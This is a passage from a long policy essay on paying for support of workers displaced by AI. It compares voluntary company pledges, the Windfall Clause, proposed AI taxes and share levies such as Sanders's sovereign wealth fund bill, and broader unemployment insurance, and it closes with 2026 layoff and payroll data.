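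This is a fair reason for a company with a small grants team, but the team could be bigger. The OpenAI Foundation chose 163 organisations for its $50 million, and Anthropic could fund an intermediary to make small grants on its behalf. The $1 million minimum is a staffing choice, and it means new groups, including those that displaced workers start themselves, have to find a larger partner or go elsewhere.

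Anthropic gives a different reason for having its own fund. Much of its public-benefit work, such as safety research and nonprofit discounts, also helps the business, so it does that work inside the company. The fund would let it pursue its mission in other ways and on a larger scale. Stipends for people its products may have put out of work are a good example, since they would bring Anthropic little commercial benefit beyond goodwill.

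But goodwill is valuable to a company about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft listing papers on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), within two weeks of announcing its $350 million. It announced the Public Benefit Fund on October 18, eight days before it filed the papers publicly. Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company was preparing for a record listing while public reactions to AI were growing more negative. OpenAI was considering its own listing around the time its Foundation pledged $250 million.

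The dates fit the suspicion that these pledges are partly public relations, but they don't prove it. Anthropic had been funding research on AI and the economy since 2025. There was also a good reason to announce the share pledge before the listing. People who bought shares in November could know that 5% was going to the fund, and they might have objected if the company had announced it afterwards.

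Anthropic's actions now are better evidence of its commitment than its actions when it made the promise. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the November sale and plans to use it for general corporate purposes, including computing (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). It no longer needs the fund to impress first-time buyers, and its public shareholders may prefer that it keep the money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test" comes when the public benefit becomes costly. By early December, the shares had been trading for only about two weeks.

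## The case for voluntary contributions from AI companies

Few advocates of voluntary contributions from AI companies think that these should replace taxes. In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here’s Why*, Santens concedes that private money cannot pay for UBI at the scale he wants. He thinks people who profit from AI should give now and support the taxes that will be needed later. This position is easier to defend than the claim that companies will solve the problem on their own.

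Santens started the AI Pledge for Humanity because he was tired of hearing technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis predict that something like UBI would be necessary. He wants them "to prove it". Wealthy signers publicly commit any share of their income or wealth they choose, and can name the project they support. Everyone else signs a petition that pressures the wealthy. The founding signers include former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They promise to back guaranteed income pilots as well as UBI, so a donation to the AI Dividend would count.

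Supporters of voluntary giving rely on three arguments, about responsibility, common inheritance and speed.

### Responsibility

The AI Dividend asks AI companies for money and pays it only to people whom AI has harmed. The reasoning behind that design goes roughly like this:

1. AI has cost some people their jobs, pay or chances of work.
2. AI companies make money from the products that did this.
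3. Those who profit from a harm should help repair it.
4. So AI companies should help support the people their products have displaced.

In the passage that BIEN reposted, Merchant wrote that the organisers would be "pushing" the companies to contribute. Pushing makes more sense if the companies owe something than if they would be doing a favour. Signers of The AI Pledge for Humanity agree that those who benefit most from AI "bear the greatest responsibility" for sharing its wealth.

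The third premise is the easiest to attack. New products constantly put people out of work, and we don't usually expect the sellers to compensate the workers. The companies that sold word processors did not support the typists who lost their jobs. The employers that buy AI also make the layoffs themselves, and they often have a choice. As Anthropic points out in a policy document, a firm can use AI to produce the same output with fewer people or to do more with the same number.

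One reply is that AI companies are much more deliberate about replacing labour than the makers of word processors were. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, notes that OpenAI's charter commits it to building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company with that goal can hardly call job losses an unforeseen side effect. The employer may share the responsibility, but the AI company is still partly responsible. Yelizarova suggests that AI companies could require large customers that automate away much of their workforce to pay into a fund or lose access to the most advanced models. She admits that this would need a lot of cooperation between companies with good reasons to back out.

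The reply gives AI companies a reason to pay something, but it doesn't settle how much. A company can accept that its products displaced some workers without knowing which ones, so "AI washing" doesn't excuse giving nothing. But if a third of the people receiving stipends had lost their jobs for other reasons, the reply would not oblige AI companies to support them.

### Common inheritance

Santens's pledge relies more on the idea that AI belongs partly to everyone. Its text describes AI's gains as "a rightful inheritance". The argument has four steps:

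1. AI companies built their systems from writing, images, music and research that people produced over generations, some of it with public money.
2. People who help create something valuable have a claim to part of what it earns.
3. Nearly everyone contributed, and no one can measure each person's part.
4. So everyone has a claim to an equal share.

The academic proposal *The AI Dividend*, which is unrelated to the pilot, defends the third step. Working out whose words shaped an AI's answer would be difficult and invasive, and paying people by the amount they write would encourage them to produce "endless drivel".

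One objection is that the companies have earned their profits. Much of the training text was available to anyone, but turning it into a useful product took skill and a lot of risky investment. The public also already benefits from AI. In a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 72% said AI had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives (Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*).

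Jay Chaudhary, a policy researcher, writes in Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) that large fortunes are normally justified as a reward for human innovation. He argues that this justification fails once AI systems improve themselves in ways their owners don't fully direct or understand. The resulting wealth would be more like oil, which many people think belongs partly to the public even when a private company extracts it.

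This goes too far, because investors would still pay for the computers and lose money if the project failed. A simpler reply is that the inheritance argument applies to only a share of the profits. Alaska typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil revenues, and oil companies still find it worthwhile to drill there.

A bigger problem is that the inheritance argument is an odd reason for voluntary giving. If the public owns part of AI's profits, companies should not get to choose whether to hand it over. Santens can avoid this problem because he also supports taxes, but a company that accepted his argument and opposed every tax would have trouble explaining why its payments should be optional.

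### The two arguments would pay different people

The responsibility argument supports paying people displaced by AI, while the inheritance argument supports paying everyone. A nurse with a secure job has as good a claim to the inheritance as Dean Grey, since both belong to the public whose work went into AI, but she has no claim to compensation for a lost job.

Three million dollars would pay 250 displaced workers $12,000 each, but it would come to less than one cent per person if divided equally among about 340 million Americans.

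Asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46% of the survey's respondents chose inheritance, the fact that AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% chose compensation for lost jobs. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that its sample does not represent any country's population. Two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and all had reliable internet access. The project also concludes that compensation leads to temporary help for people who can show harm, which is a fair description of the AI Dividend.

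Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes charging AI companies for using common knowledge and separately charging businesses that replace workers with AI. The second charge would depend on the wages those businesses no longer pay.

Someone who believes in common inheritance can still favor paying displaced workers first, but this takes a further premise, such as that scarce money should go where people need it most. In the same survey, 55% said that a fund with a limited budget should give more to fewer people in genuine need. An essay in Democracy Journal similarly objects to using up AI revenue on equal payments to everyone, whatever their circumstances. But if need decides who gets the money, it is harder to explain why someone who lost a job for reasons other than AI should get nothing.

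### Speed

A company can decide within a week to make a gift. A law has to pass a legislature and may face a court challenge, and then an agency has to set up the payments. People who have just lost their income have rent to pay in the meantime. The argument is that if companies give first, they can help some of these people now, and lawmakers can later copy whatever worked.

The AI Dividend went from a longer-term idea to monthly payments in about two months, which gives some support to the claim that voluntary programs can start quickly. It is less likely to show lawmakers what works, because it has no comparison group. The AI companies have been slower and have not announced a gift after more than eight months.

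Critics worry that voluntary giving could delay a law by making it seem less necessary. A writer in The New Republic described one AI entrepreneur's assurances about basic income as "an easy way to dismiss worries" about mass unemployment. Some evidence for this concern comes from supporters of voluntary commitments. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies promise to give away part of any extreme future profits, and lists a lower risk of heavy taxation among the benefits to them.

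Santens would judge a company by its lobbying as well as its donations. He says nobody can credibly support a shared dividend "while lobbying against the means to fund one". Some AI leaders could at least meet the requirement of supporting a dividend. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a UBI, according to Fortune. What a donor tells legislators after making a gift will largely determine whether the gift speeds up a law or delays it.

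### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is the most developed plan for voluntary giving. A company would sign a binding contract now, before it knows whether AI will make it extremely rich, to donate part of its profits if that happens. The contract would be with a separate body that distributes the money. O'Keefe and colleagues use yearly profits of about 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a windfall.

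Signing early matters because the promise has a low expected cost while a windfall is unlikely. A company that already expects trillions of dollars has much more to lose by signing.

The amount owed rises in brackets, as with income tax. The researchers give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion before tax in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

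| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this bracket | The company's profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profits. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its bracket, so the company always keeps more by earning more.

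Even this much money would not remove the conflict between the two moral arguments. It could pay about 40 million displaced workers $12,000 each for a year, or give everyone in the world about $49 if the population had reached 10 billion by then.

The 1% bracket is partly meant to get the company used to paying, and the distributor used to handling the money, before the sums become huge. Early payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the contract to be binding.

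#### Can directors agree to it?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can promise to give away $488 billion without breaching their duty to act in their company's interests under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there generally defer to directors' business decisions, including charitable gifts that bring only goodwill. The gift must be reasonable, and judges have used the tax code's limit on corporate charitable deductions, 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

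The key claim is that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. The researchers suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the windfall in their example and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars. The drug maker Gilead, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million, also in 2010 dollars.

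The formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 is more usual and gives a cost of about $1.1 billion. A very large company could still afford that, but it is more than two and a half times Gilead's giving, compared with about one and a half times under the original formula.

They compare the promise with share options. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year, so the grant could have been reasonable at the time, even though it looks absurdly generous in hindsight.

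This legal argument gets weaker as AI companies become more successful. By the researchers' method, increasing the chance of a windfall from 1% to 20% raises the expected cost to about $13 billion, and an earlier windfall would raise it further. Directors would then need to show much larger benefits from signing. The researchers recognised that time was limited, but the clause has "mostly sat on the shelf" since they published it, according to Valenti, a product manager who is trying to revive the idea.

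#### Would the money arrive?

Yelizarova doubts that the original design is strong enough, because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits to stay below a threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated some of this. They would count subsidiaries' profits, and they argue that a company could not legally empty its accounts through dividends before paying what it owed. But they accept that other loopholes probably remain, and say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause.

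In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a tax might still be better, but they see two advantages in a contract. It requires individual companies to agree instead of a political majority, and it can send money abroad, whereas a national tax would mostly benefit the country that collects it.

The main problem for someone who has lost a job in 2026 is the threshold. Valenti's figures imply that world output is about $110 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed $110 billion. A fast-growing AI company could displace many workers while making no profit. But even at the lowest rate, a company with $150 billion in profits would owe $400 million, about 133 times the AI Dividend pilot's $3 million target.

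### What a one-off gift lacks

A gift to the AI Dividend could help people almost immediately, which the Windfall Clause could not. But once the money ran out, supporting anyone else would require another gift, which the organisers could not demand. The size of the gift would also not be tied to the donor's profits.

Donors also change their minds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent $14 million of his own money on a basic income study, but Business Insider reports that he no longer thinks universal basic income is a good plan. A signed contract would bind a company even if its chief executive stopped believing in basic income.

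Companies that wait until they are rich to give can also find that their money is unwelcome. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

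The clause's best feature is its binding commitment, which an AI company could adopt without the enormous threshold. The company could sign a five-year contract to give the Fund for Guaranteed Income 0.01% of its revenue, which would be $3 million a year on revenue of $30 billion. The Fund could then promise each new group a full year of payments without first looking for another donor. The contract would not require the company's rivals to contribute.

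## The case for making AI companies pay by law

An AI company that gives money to displaced workers bears the whole cost, but its rivals share the benefits. If the gift makes the public less angry about AI, or less keen on harsh rules, companies that gave nothing gain too. This free-rider problem is the main argument for a levy, because a law can make all the companies pay.

Suppose there are only two AI companies, and each must decide whether to give $100 million. Each gift brings the industry $160 million worth of goodwill and calm, which the two companies share equally. The table shows the first company's net gain or loss.

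| | Its rival gives $100 million | Its rival gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It gives $100 million | Gains $60 million | Loses $20 million |
| It gives nothing | Gains $80 million | Gains nothing |

Whatever its rival does, the first company is $20 million better off keeping its money. The rival is in the same position, so neither gives. If a law made both pay, each would gain $60 million. A purely selfish company could therefore support a $100 million levy while refusing to give the same amount voluntarily.

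The problem gets worse with more companies. If there were ten, a company that gave $100 million alone would get back only $16 million, though each would still gain $60 million if all ten paid.

Real companies do give, partly because some of the goodwill goes only to the donor. If having its name on the gift were worth another $30 million to the first company, it would come out ahead by giving, whether or not its rival gave. But a second $100 million probably wins a donor less praise than the first. So we should expect companies to give something, but much less than they would accept under a law. The pledges AI companies made in 2026 fit this pattern, though they would also fit a simple reluctance to spend.

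Free-riding explains much less about the AI Dividend's own fundraising. A $3 million gift would be so small for a large AI company that rivals who gave nothing would gain no edge. Free-riding matters once the sums are large enough to affect prices or research budgets.

Anthropic accepts similar reasoning, writing in its policy summary that "voluntary action isn't a substitute" for rules that bind every company equally. In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) likewise argues that a firm that slows automation on its own "simply cedes the market" to the others.

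### A right to support

Even if companies gave generously, workers would still depend on a donor's choice. The AI Dividend can pay one copywriter $12,000 and have nothing left for a colleague who lost the same job, and that colleague has no court or agency to appeal to. A law can define who qualifies and give all of them a claim they can enforce. Workers would also have less reason to worry about offending a donor, which matters when one of the programme's organisers campaigns against how technology companies use AI.

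In *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, Saunders argues that the powerful can withdraw a gift more easily than a concession that workers won through strikes and votes. He also gives the best counterexample. In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck created social insurance to weaken the socialists, and it lasted a century even though workers had not forced it on him. Saunders answers that Bismarck did not own the companies that had to pay, whereas AI companies are helping to design the scheme that is supposed to bind them.

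Support established by law can still shrink. Alaska's yearly oil dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, according to the findings in Senator Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

### The main proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Who would pay, and on what | Who would receive | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, in new shares equal to half of the company | Everyone in the US, directly or through public services | About $1,000 a person a year at first | Introduced June 18, still in committee in August |
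| Bores's plan | AI companies and their business customers, through a tax on AI use, share warrants and smaller tax write-offs | Americans generally, plus training and AI oversight | Not given | Bores lost his primary in June |
| Talarico's plan | AI companies, by a method not yet explained | Every citizen | Not given | Talarico won his Senate race in November |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Undecided for its public fund, with possible taxes on capital gains, corporate income and automated labour | Every citizen | Not given | Company proposal |
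| Anthropic's framework | Government at first, with possible taxes on AI use, capital gains or consumption later | Depends on the unemployment rate | Not given | Company proposal |

Several other politicians would direct the money more directly to workers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an AI Horizon Fund in September that would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Saunders reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing data centers' electricity use and AI billionaires' wealth, with the money going to displaced workers. Of all these plans, Warren's comes closest to paying the same people as the AI Dividend.

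### Sanders's bill

The bill would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. It would cover any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued more shares, including as employee pay, it would have to issue the same number to the public fund.

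Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. If that money went only to displaced workers, it could pay 29 million of them $12,000 each.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives the wrong payment period in its headline. The plan would pay $1,000 a year. Monthly payments of $1,000 would cost about $4 trillion a year and use up the fund in under two years.

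The bill does not guarantee even the yearly $1,000. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on things such as health care, education and housing. Congress would have to approve the spending, and it could put most of the money into housing and send people very little. A bill that writes the payment into law would better serve anyone who wants support to be a right.

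In August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

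The idea is more popular than that record suggests. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). President Trump has also talked about the public owning "pieces" of AI companies, though he has not endorsed Sanders's version.

### The plans of Bores and Talarico

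Alex Bores designed his dividend as insurance, so it would start paying only after AI had visibly hurt workers. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, he lists the possible triggers: a lasting fall in the share of people who work or want to, squeezed wages in affected industries, and fast productivity growth without matching job growth.

Part of the money would come from a "token tax" on commercial use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Bores would also reduce the tax write-offs for investing in AI when the investment leads to less work for people.

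The government would also get warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, and a warrant lets the government buy them at $300. The government gains nothing unless the price passes $300, but at $500 it gains $200 a share. So investors would give up little unless the company did extremely well, which Bores thinks is when workers would most need the money.

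That last step is doubtful. If AI companies compete hard enough to keep prices and profits low, cheap AI could replace many workers while the shares never reach $300. The token tax would still raise money then, which is a good reason to have both.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23. Micah Lasher led him 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

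James Talarico did better, winning the Texas Senate seat on November 3 (Schneider, 2026, *Democrat James Talarico wins Texas Senate seat*), so an advocate of a public AI dividend will join the Senate in January. But his plan is much less detailed than Bores's. KSAT's *James Talarico rolls out economic agenda* (2026) describes a stake in American AI companies for every citizen, but gives no amount and doesn't explain how the public would get the shares. Sanders's bill would be one way to transfer them.

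### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. AI companies would provide some of the starting money, according to The Next Web (2026), but The Decoder notes that OpenAI left companies and policymakers to work out the financing.

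OpenAI also suggests that policymakers "could" raise taxes on capital gains "at the top" and on corporate income, and perhaps add "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman called the blueprint a starting point.

Anthropic's framework, from June, sets out different measures for three levels of unemployment:

- **About 5%.** The government would give more Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It would also pay for wage insurance and training grants.
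- **About 10%.** Unemployment insurance would last longer. People who had used it up, or who could not find a first job after a documented search, could get monthly payments.
- **Above historical peaks.** A large share of the workforce would need lasting income support, possibly through UBI or a public fund, and the government would need new taxes to pay for it.

The monthly payments at 10% unemployment are the closest of these to the AI Dividend, and they would cover the aspiring software engineers whom unemployment insurance leaves out. But unemployment was only 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework, according to Fortune, so it would have to more than double before the payments began.

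New taxes on AI are much further off. Anthropic lists levies on AI use, higher capital gains taxes and several other possibilities for the third level, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Gizmodo took the third level to mean US unemployment above its Great Depression peak of about 25%, which is nearly six times the rate in June.

The unemployment rate is also an awkward trigger because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Nicholas Salazar worries that some AI-displaced workers will leave the workforce for good. If they did, the official rate would fall, which could delay the help meant for them. Anthropic recognises this weakness and wants governments to watch wages and labour force participation as well.

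### Can the government tax companies that make no profit?

A tax on profits would raise little from an AI company that spends everything it earns on computers and research. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

A tax on use avoids this problem. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, applied at the point of sale. A company with $30 billion in sales and $35 billion in costs would owe no tax on profits, but a 1% surcharge on its sales would raise $300 million, enough to pay the AI Dividend's stipend to 25,000 people for a year. The surcharge could also cover foreign companies that sell to American customers, so they would not escape a tax that American companies had to pay. It would miss businesses that download a free model and run it on their own computers, since they buy no tokens.

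A tax paid in shares also works when companies have no profits, but shares do not provide cash until someone sells them or the company pays a dividend. Sanders said the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call. For the fund to receive $350 billion that way, the companies would have to pay $700 billion, because the owners of the other half of the shares would get the same amount. If dividends came to 1% of the companies' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 a person.

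The fund could make up the difference by selling shares. An essay from the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project suggests regular sales, as well as government borrowing backed by the shares. But the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell them at all. The bill's wording may still allow voluntary sales. Because the promised $1,000 depends heavily on whether it does, Sanders should clarify this if he reintroduces the bill.

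### Would investors and the courts accept it?

An investor who expects to lose half of a successful company will pay less for a share of it. The American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad.

A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if people in the United States continued to run it or if most of its shareholders stayed the same, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. These rules might keep existing companies from leaving, but they would not stop founders from starting new ones in other countries.

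The $200 million threshold would also give companies near it a strong reason to stop growing. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would have to hand over half its ownership. Congress could fix this with rates that rise gradually, like those in the Windfall Clause.

Control is harder to fix because it is part of what Sanders wants. The fund would vote its shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare ahead of the other owners' profits. Sanders told reporters that the directors could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. That would protect workers but might reduce the profits that pay for everyone's $1,000. Over time, voters might come to prefer a larger dividend to that protection.

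Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the related objection that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. DeHaven also says that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds grew out of resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that the public already has a claim to AI because the public's work went into it. Someone who accepts that inheritance argument could still prefer non-voting shares, which would give the public the income and remove much of the conflict of interest.

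The bill would almost certainly be challenged in court. The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Sanders calls his measure an excise tax, which does not have to be divided this way. Companies would reply that a demand for half their shares is a tax on ownership, or a seizure. The outcome is hard to predict because companies normally pay federal taxes in money rather than shares. A token tax looks much safer because it resembles ordinary taxes on fuel and alcohol.

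### Who would really bear the cost?

A company that must pay the government may pass the cost on to someone else. If all AI companies owed a 5% token tax, they would probably raise their prices, and a charity or small shop that uses AI would pay more. So would a laid-off worker using AI to build a project for a résumé, unless the tax applied only to commercial use, as Bores proposes.

Higher AI prices would protect some jobs, which some supporters want. Suppose an employer can have the same work done by an AI system for $50,000 a year or by a person for $52,000. A 5% tax raises the cost of the AI system to $52,500, so the person keeps the job. But the tax would also discourage a hospital from using AI to catch errors its staff had missed, which replaces nobody. It would be hard to tax only the uses that replace workers.

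Companies would find it harder to pass a one-time tax paid in shares on to customers, because it would not raise the cost of serving each one. The tax would fall mainly on existing shareholders, including founders and venture capitalists, but also employees who receive part of their pay in shares and the charities that own part of Anthropic.

### Laws are slow

The first AI Dividend recipients will probably receive their last payments in the spring of 2027, and workers are unlikely to be receiving money under any of these proposals by then. That delay is a good reason for companies to give now, but it is not an argument against a levy, since a company can give this year and pay a tax later.

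Lawmakers could also avoid part of the delay by adopting automatic triggers like those Bores proposed. Congress could debate the rules now, and payments could begin later without another vote. The systems that send the money also need work. Anthropic points out that many states took months to set up emergency unemployment benefits during the pandemic.

Bores also thinks waiting makes a law harder to pass, because AI companies will have more money to fight it once they are extremely rich.

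### Do the companies mean it?

Some people suspect that AI companies endorse taxes planned for the distant future to avoid paying taxes sooner. A company gives up very little by supporting a tax that may never take effect, and doing so can make it look responsible while lawmakers debate taxes it might owe next year.

The timing in Anthropic's framework and the vagueness of OpenAI's blueprint both fit this suspicion. Politicians can also make the companies' support sound firmer than it is. Sanders's bill credits Anthropic with proposing a sovereign wealth fund, but his summary links to a page of policy ideas that Anthropic says there are not necessarily its own positions.

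Anthropic has an honest reason for leaving new taxes until last. It argues that a temporary rise in unemployment calls for temporary help, which governments normally borrow to pay for, and that permanent taxes make more sense if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. This is standard economics, but it doesn't explain why taxpayers in general should pay for the temporary help when AI companies caused part of the need for it.

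Dario Amodei clearly wants people like himself to influence any AI tax, but his public comments are also hard to read as a plan to delay one. According to Saunders, he told fellow billionaires to support a good version of AI taxation now, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

Bores told Axios that AI companies could show they believed their own warnings by supporting his plan, and that otherwise they were "putting window dressing out there".

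The evidence from spending on his primary is mixed. Leading the Future, a political group whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $7.6 million against him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help him, even though he wanted to tax AI use and give the government a stake in companies like Anthropic. A company that cared mainly about avoiding such taxes would probably not have funded those groups.

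Both sides were probably thinking more about regulation than about the dividend. Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and the industry's political groups were already targeting him when he announced his plan in April. So the spending is weak evidence of what either company thinks about being taxed.

The free-rider argument suggests a better test, which is whether a company supports a small tax on all AI companies now. A company that holds back only because its rivals won't pay should welcome one. A 0.1% tax on $100 billion in combined revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough to pay more than 8,000 recipients for a year. Anthropic writes that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but its framework proposes no tax on AI companies at 5% or 10% unemployment.

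## The case for helping all jobless workers, whatever the cause

Congress could tax AI companies and put the money into unemployment insurance instead of a special fund for workers displaced by AI. Unemployment insurance treats a laid-off cashier and a laid-off programmer alike, regardless of why their employers no longer needed them.

Philip Luck, the think-tank economist who backs expanding unemployment insurance, told Business Insider that he also wants more anti-poverty aid. He thinks well-designed means testing should direct limited money to the people who need it most. Neither kind of aid requires workers to prove that AI took their job, but they distribute money differently. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage, so a programmer usually gets more than a cashier. Means-tested aid depends on income and often savings, so a programmer with a large severance payment might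 get nothing.

Part of the case is fairness. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, writes in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) that it would be perverse to help someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more generously than a low-wage worker who loses a job for another reason.

Nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay on unemployment insurance in The Argument, cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested a decade ago that no one should train as a radiologist any more. If Congress had responded with subsidies for radiologists, it would have spent the money on a profession that is still in demand.

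### Three applicants

Suppose a fund for AI-displaced workers gets three applications.

The first is from a call-centre worker whose employer installed an AI system to answer customers and closed her team a month later. Even in a case this clear, the employer might have been about to move the work abroad, and she would have lost the job anyway. But a sensible caseworker would approve her.

The second applicant is a programmer. His company laid off 100 programmers, blamed the economy, and kept the rest, who now use AI to write much of their code. Suppose it would have laid off 70 of the 100 even without AI, so AI caused the other 30 job losses. Perhaps no one, including his manager, can tell whether his was one of them. If the fund pays all 100, most of its money goes to people who would have lost their jobs anyway, but if it pays none, the 30 it exists to help would get nothing.

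The third is a graduate who has applied for hundreds of jobs without an offer. Suppose 150 graduates would have competed for 100 jobs, and AI reduces the jobs to 81. Then 69 graduates have no job instead of 50, and no one can tell from the rejection emails which 19 would have been hired without AI.

Unemployment insurance would probably cover the call-centre worker and the programmer, but not the graduate. Aid based on need could cover all three if they had little money.

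A special fund would also give employers new reasons to misstate why they cut jobs. If the fund cost them nothing, they could cite AI as the cause on every layoff notice as a favour to departing staff. If they had to pay a levy for each job they replaced with AI, they would blame the economy. Unemployment insurance already has a milder version of this problem, because in most states an employer's taxes rise when its former workers claim benefits. The researcher Alexander Hertel-Fernandez told Fortune (2026) that a quarter of applicants say their employers tried to contest their claims.

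### The layoffs that employers blame on AI

The best-known count of AI layoffs relies on the reasons employers give for the job cuts they announce. It comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In November 2026, US employers announced 75,321 cuts, the most for that month since 2022 (Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*). They attributed 28% of these to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

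AI-attributed job cuts totaled 20,992 in November and 142,393 in the first 11 months of the year, up 160% on the same period of 2025, according to a Chinese summary of the report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Paying each of those people the AI Dividend's full stipend for a year would cost about $1.7 billion.

AI's share of all announced job cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, partly because other cuts fell by about half, with government cuts down 92%.

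November's count was also more than 16 times October's. AI's ability to replace people can't have grown that much in a month. The count varies so widely because a few big companies can announce years of cuts at once. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of the affected workers are still in their jobs, and others may retire before the cuts reach them.

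The count could also be too low. It leaves out the graduate, since companies don't announce the people they never hired, and would leave out the programmer because his company blamed the economy.

### What the employment data show

Payroll records don't depend on what employers choose to say. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

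Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others.

The researchers found no such gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employment grew about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

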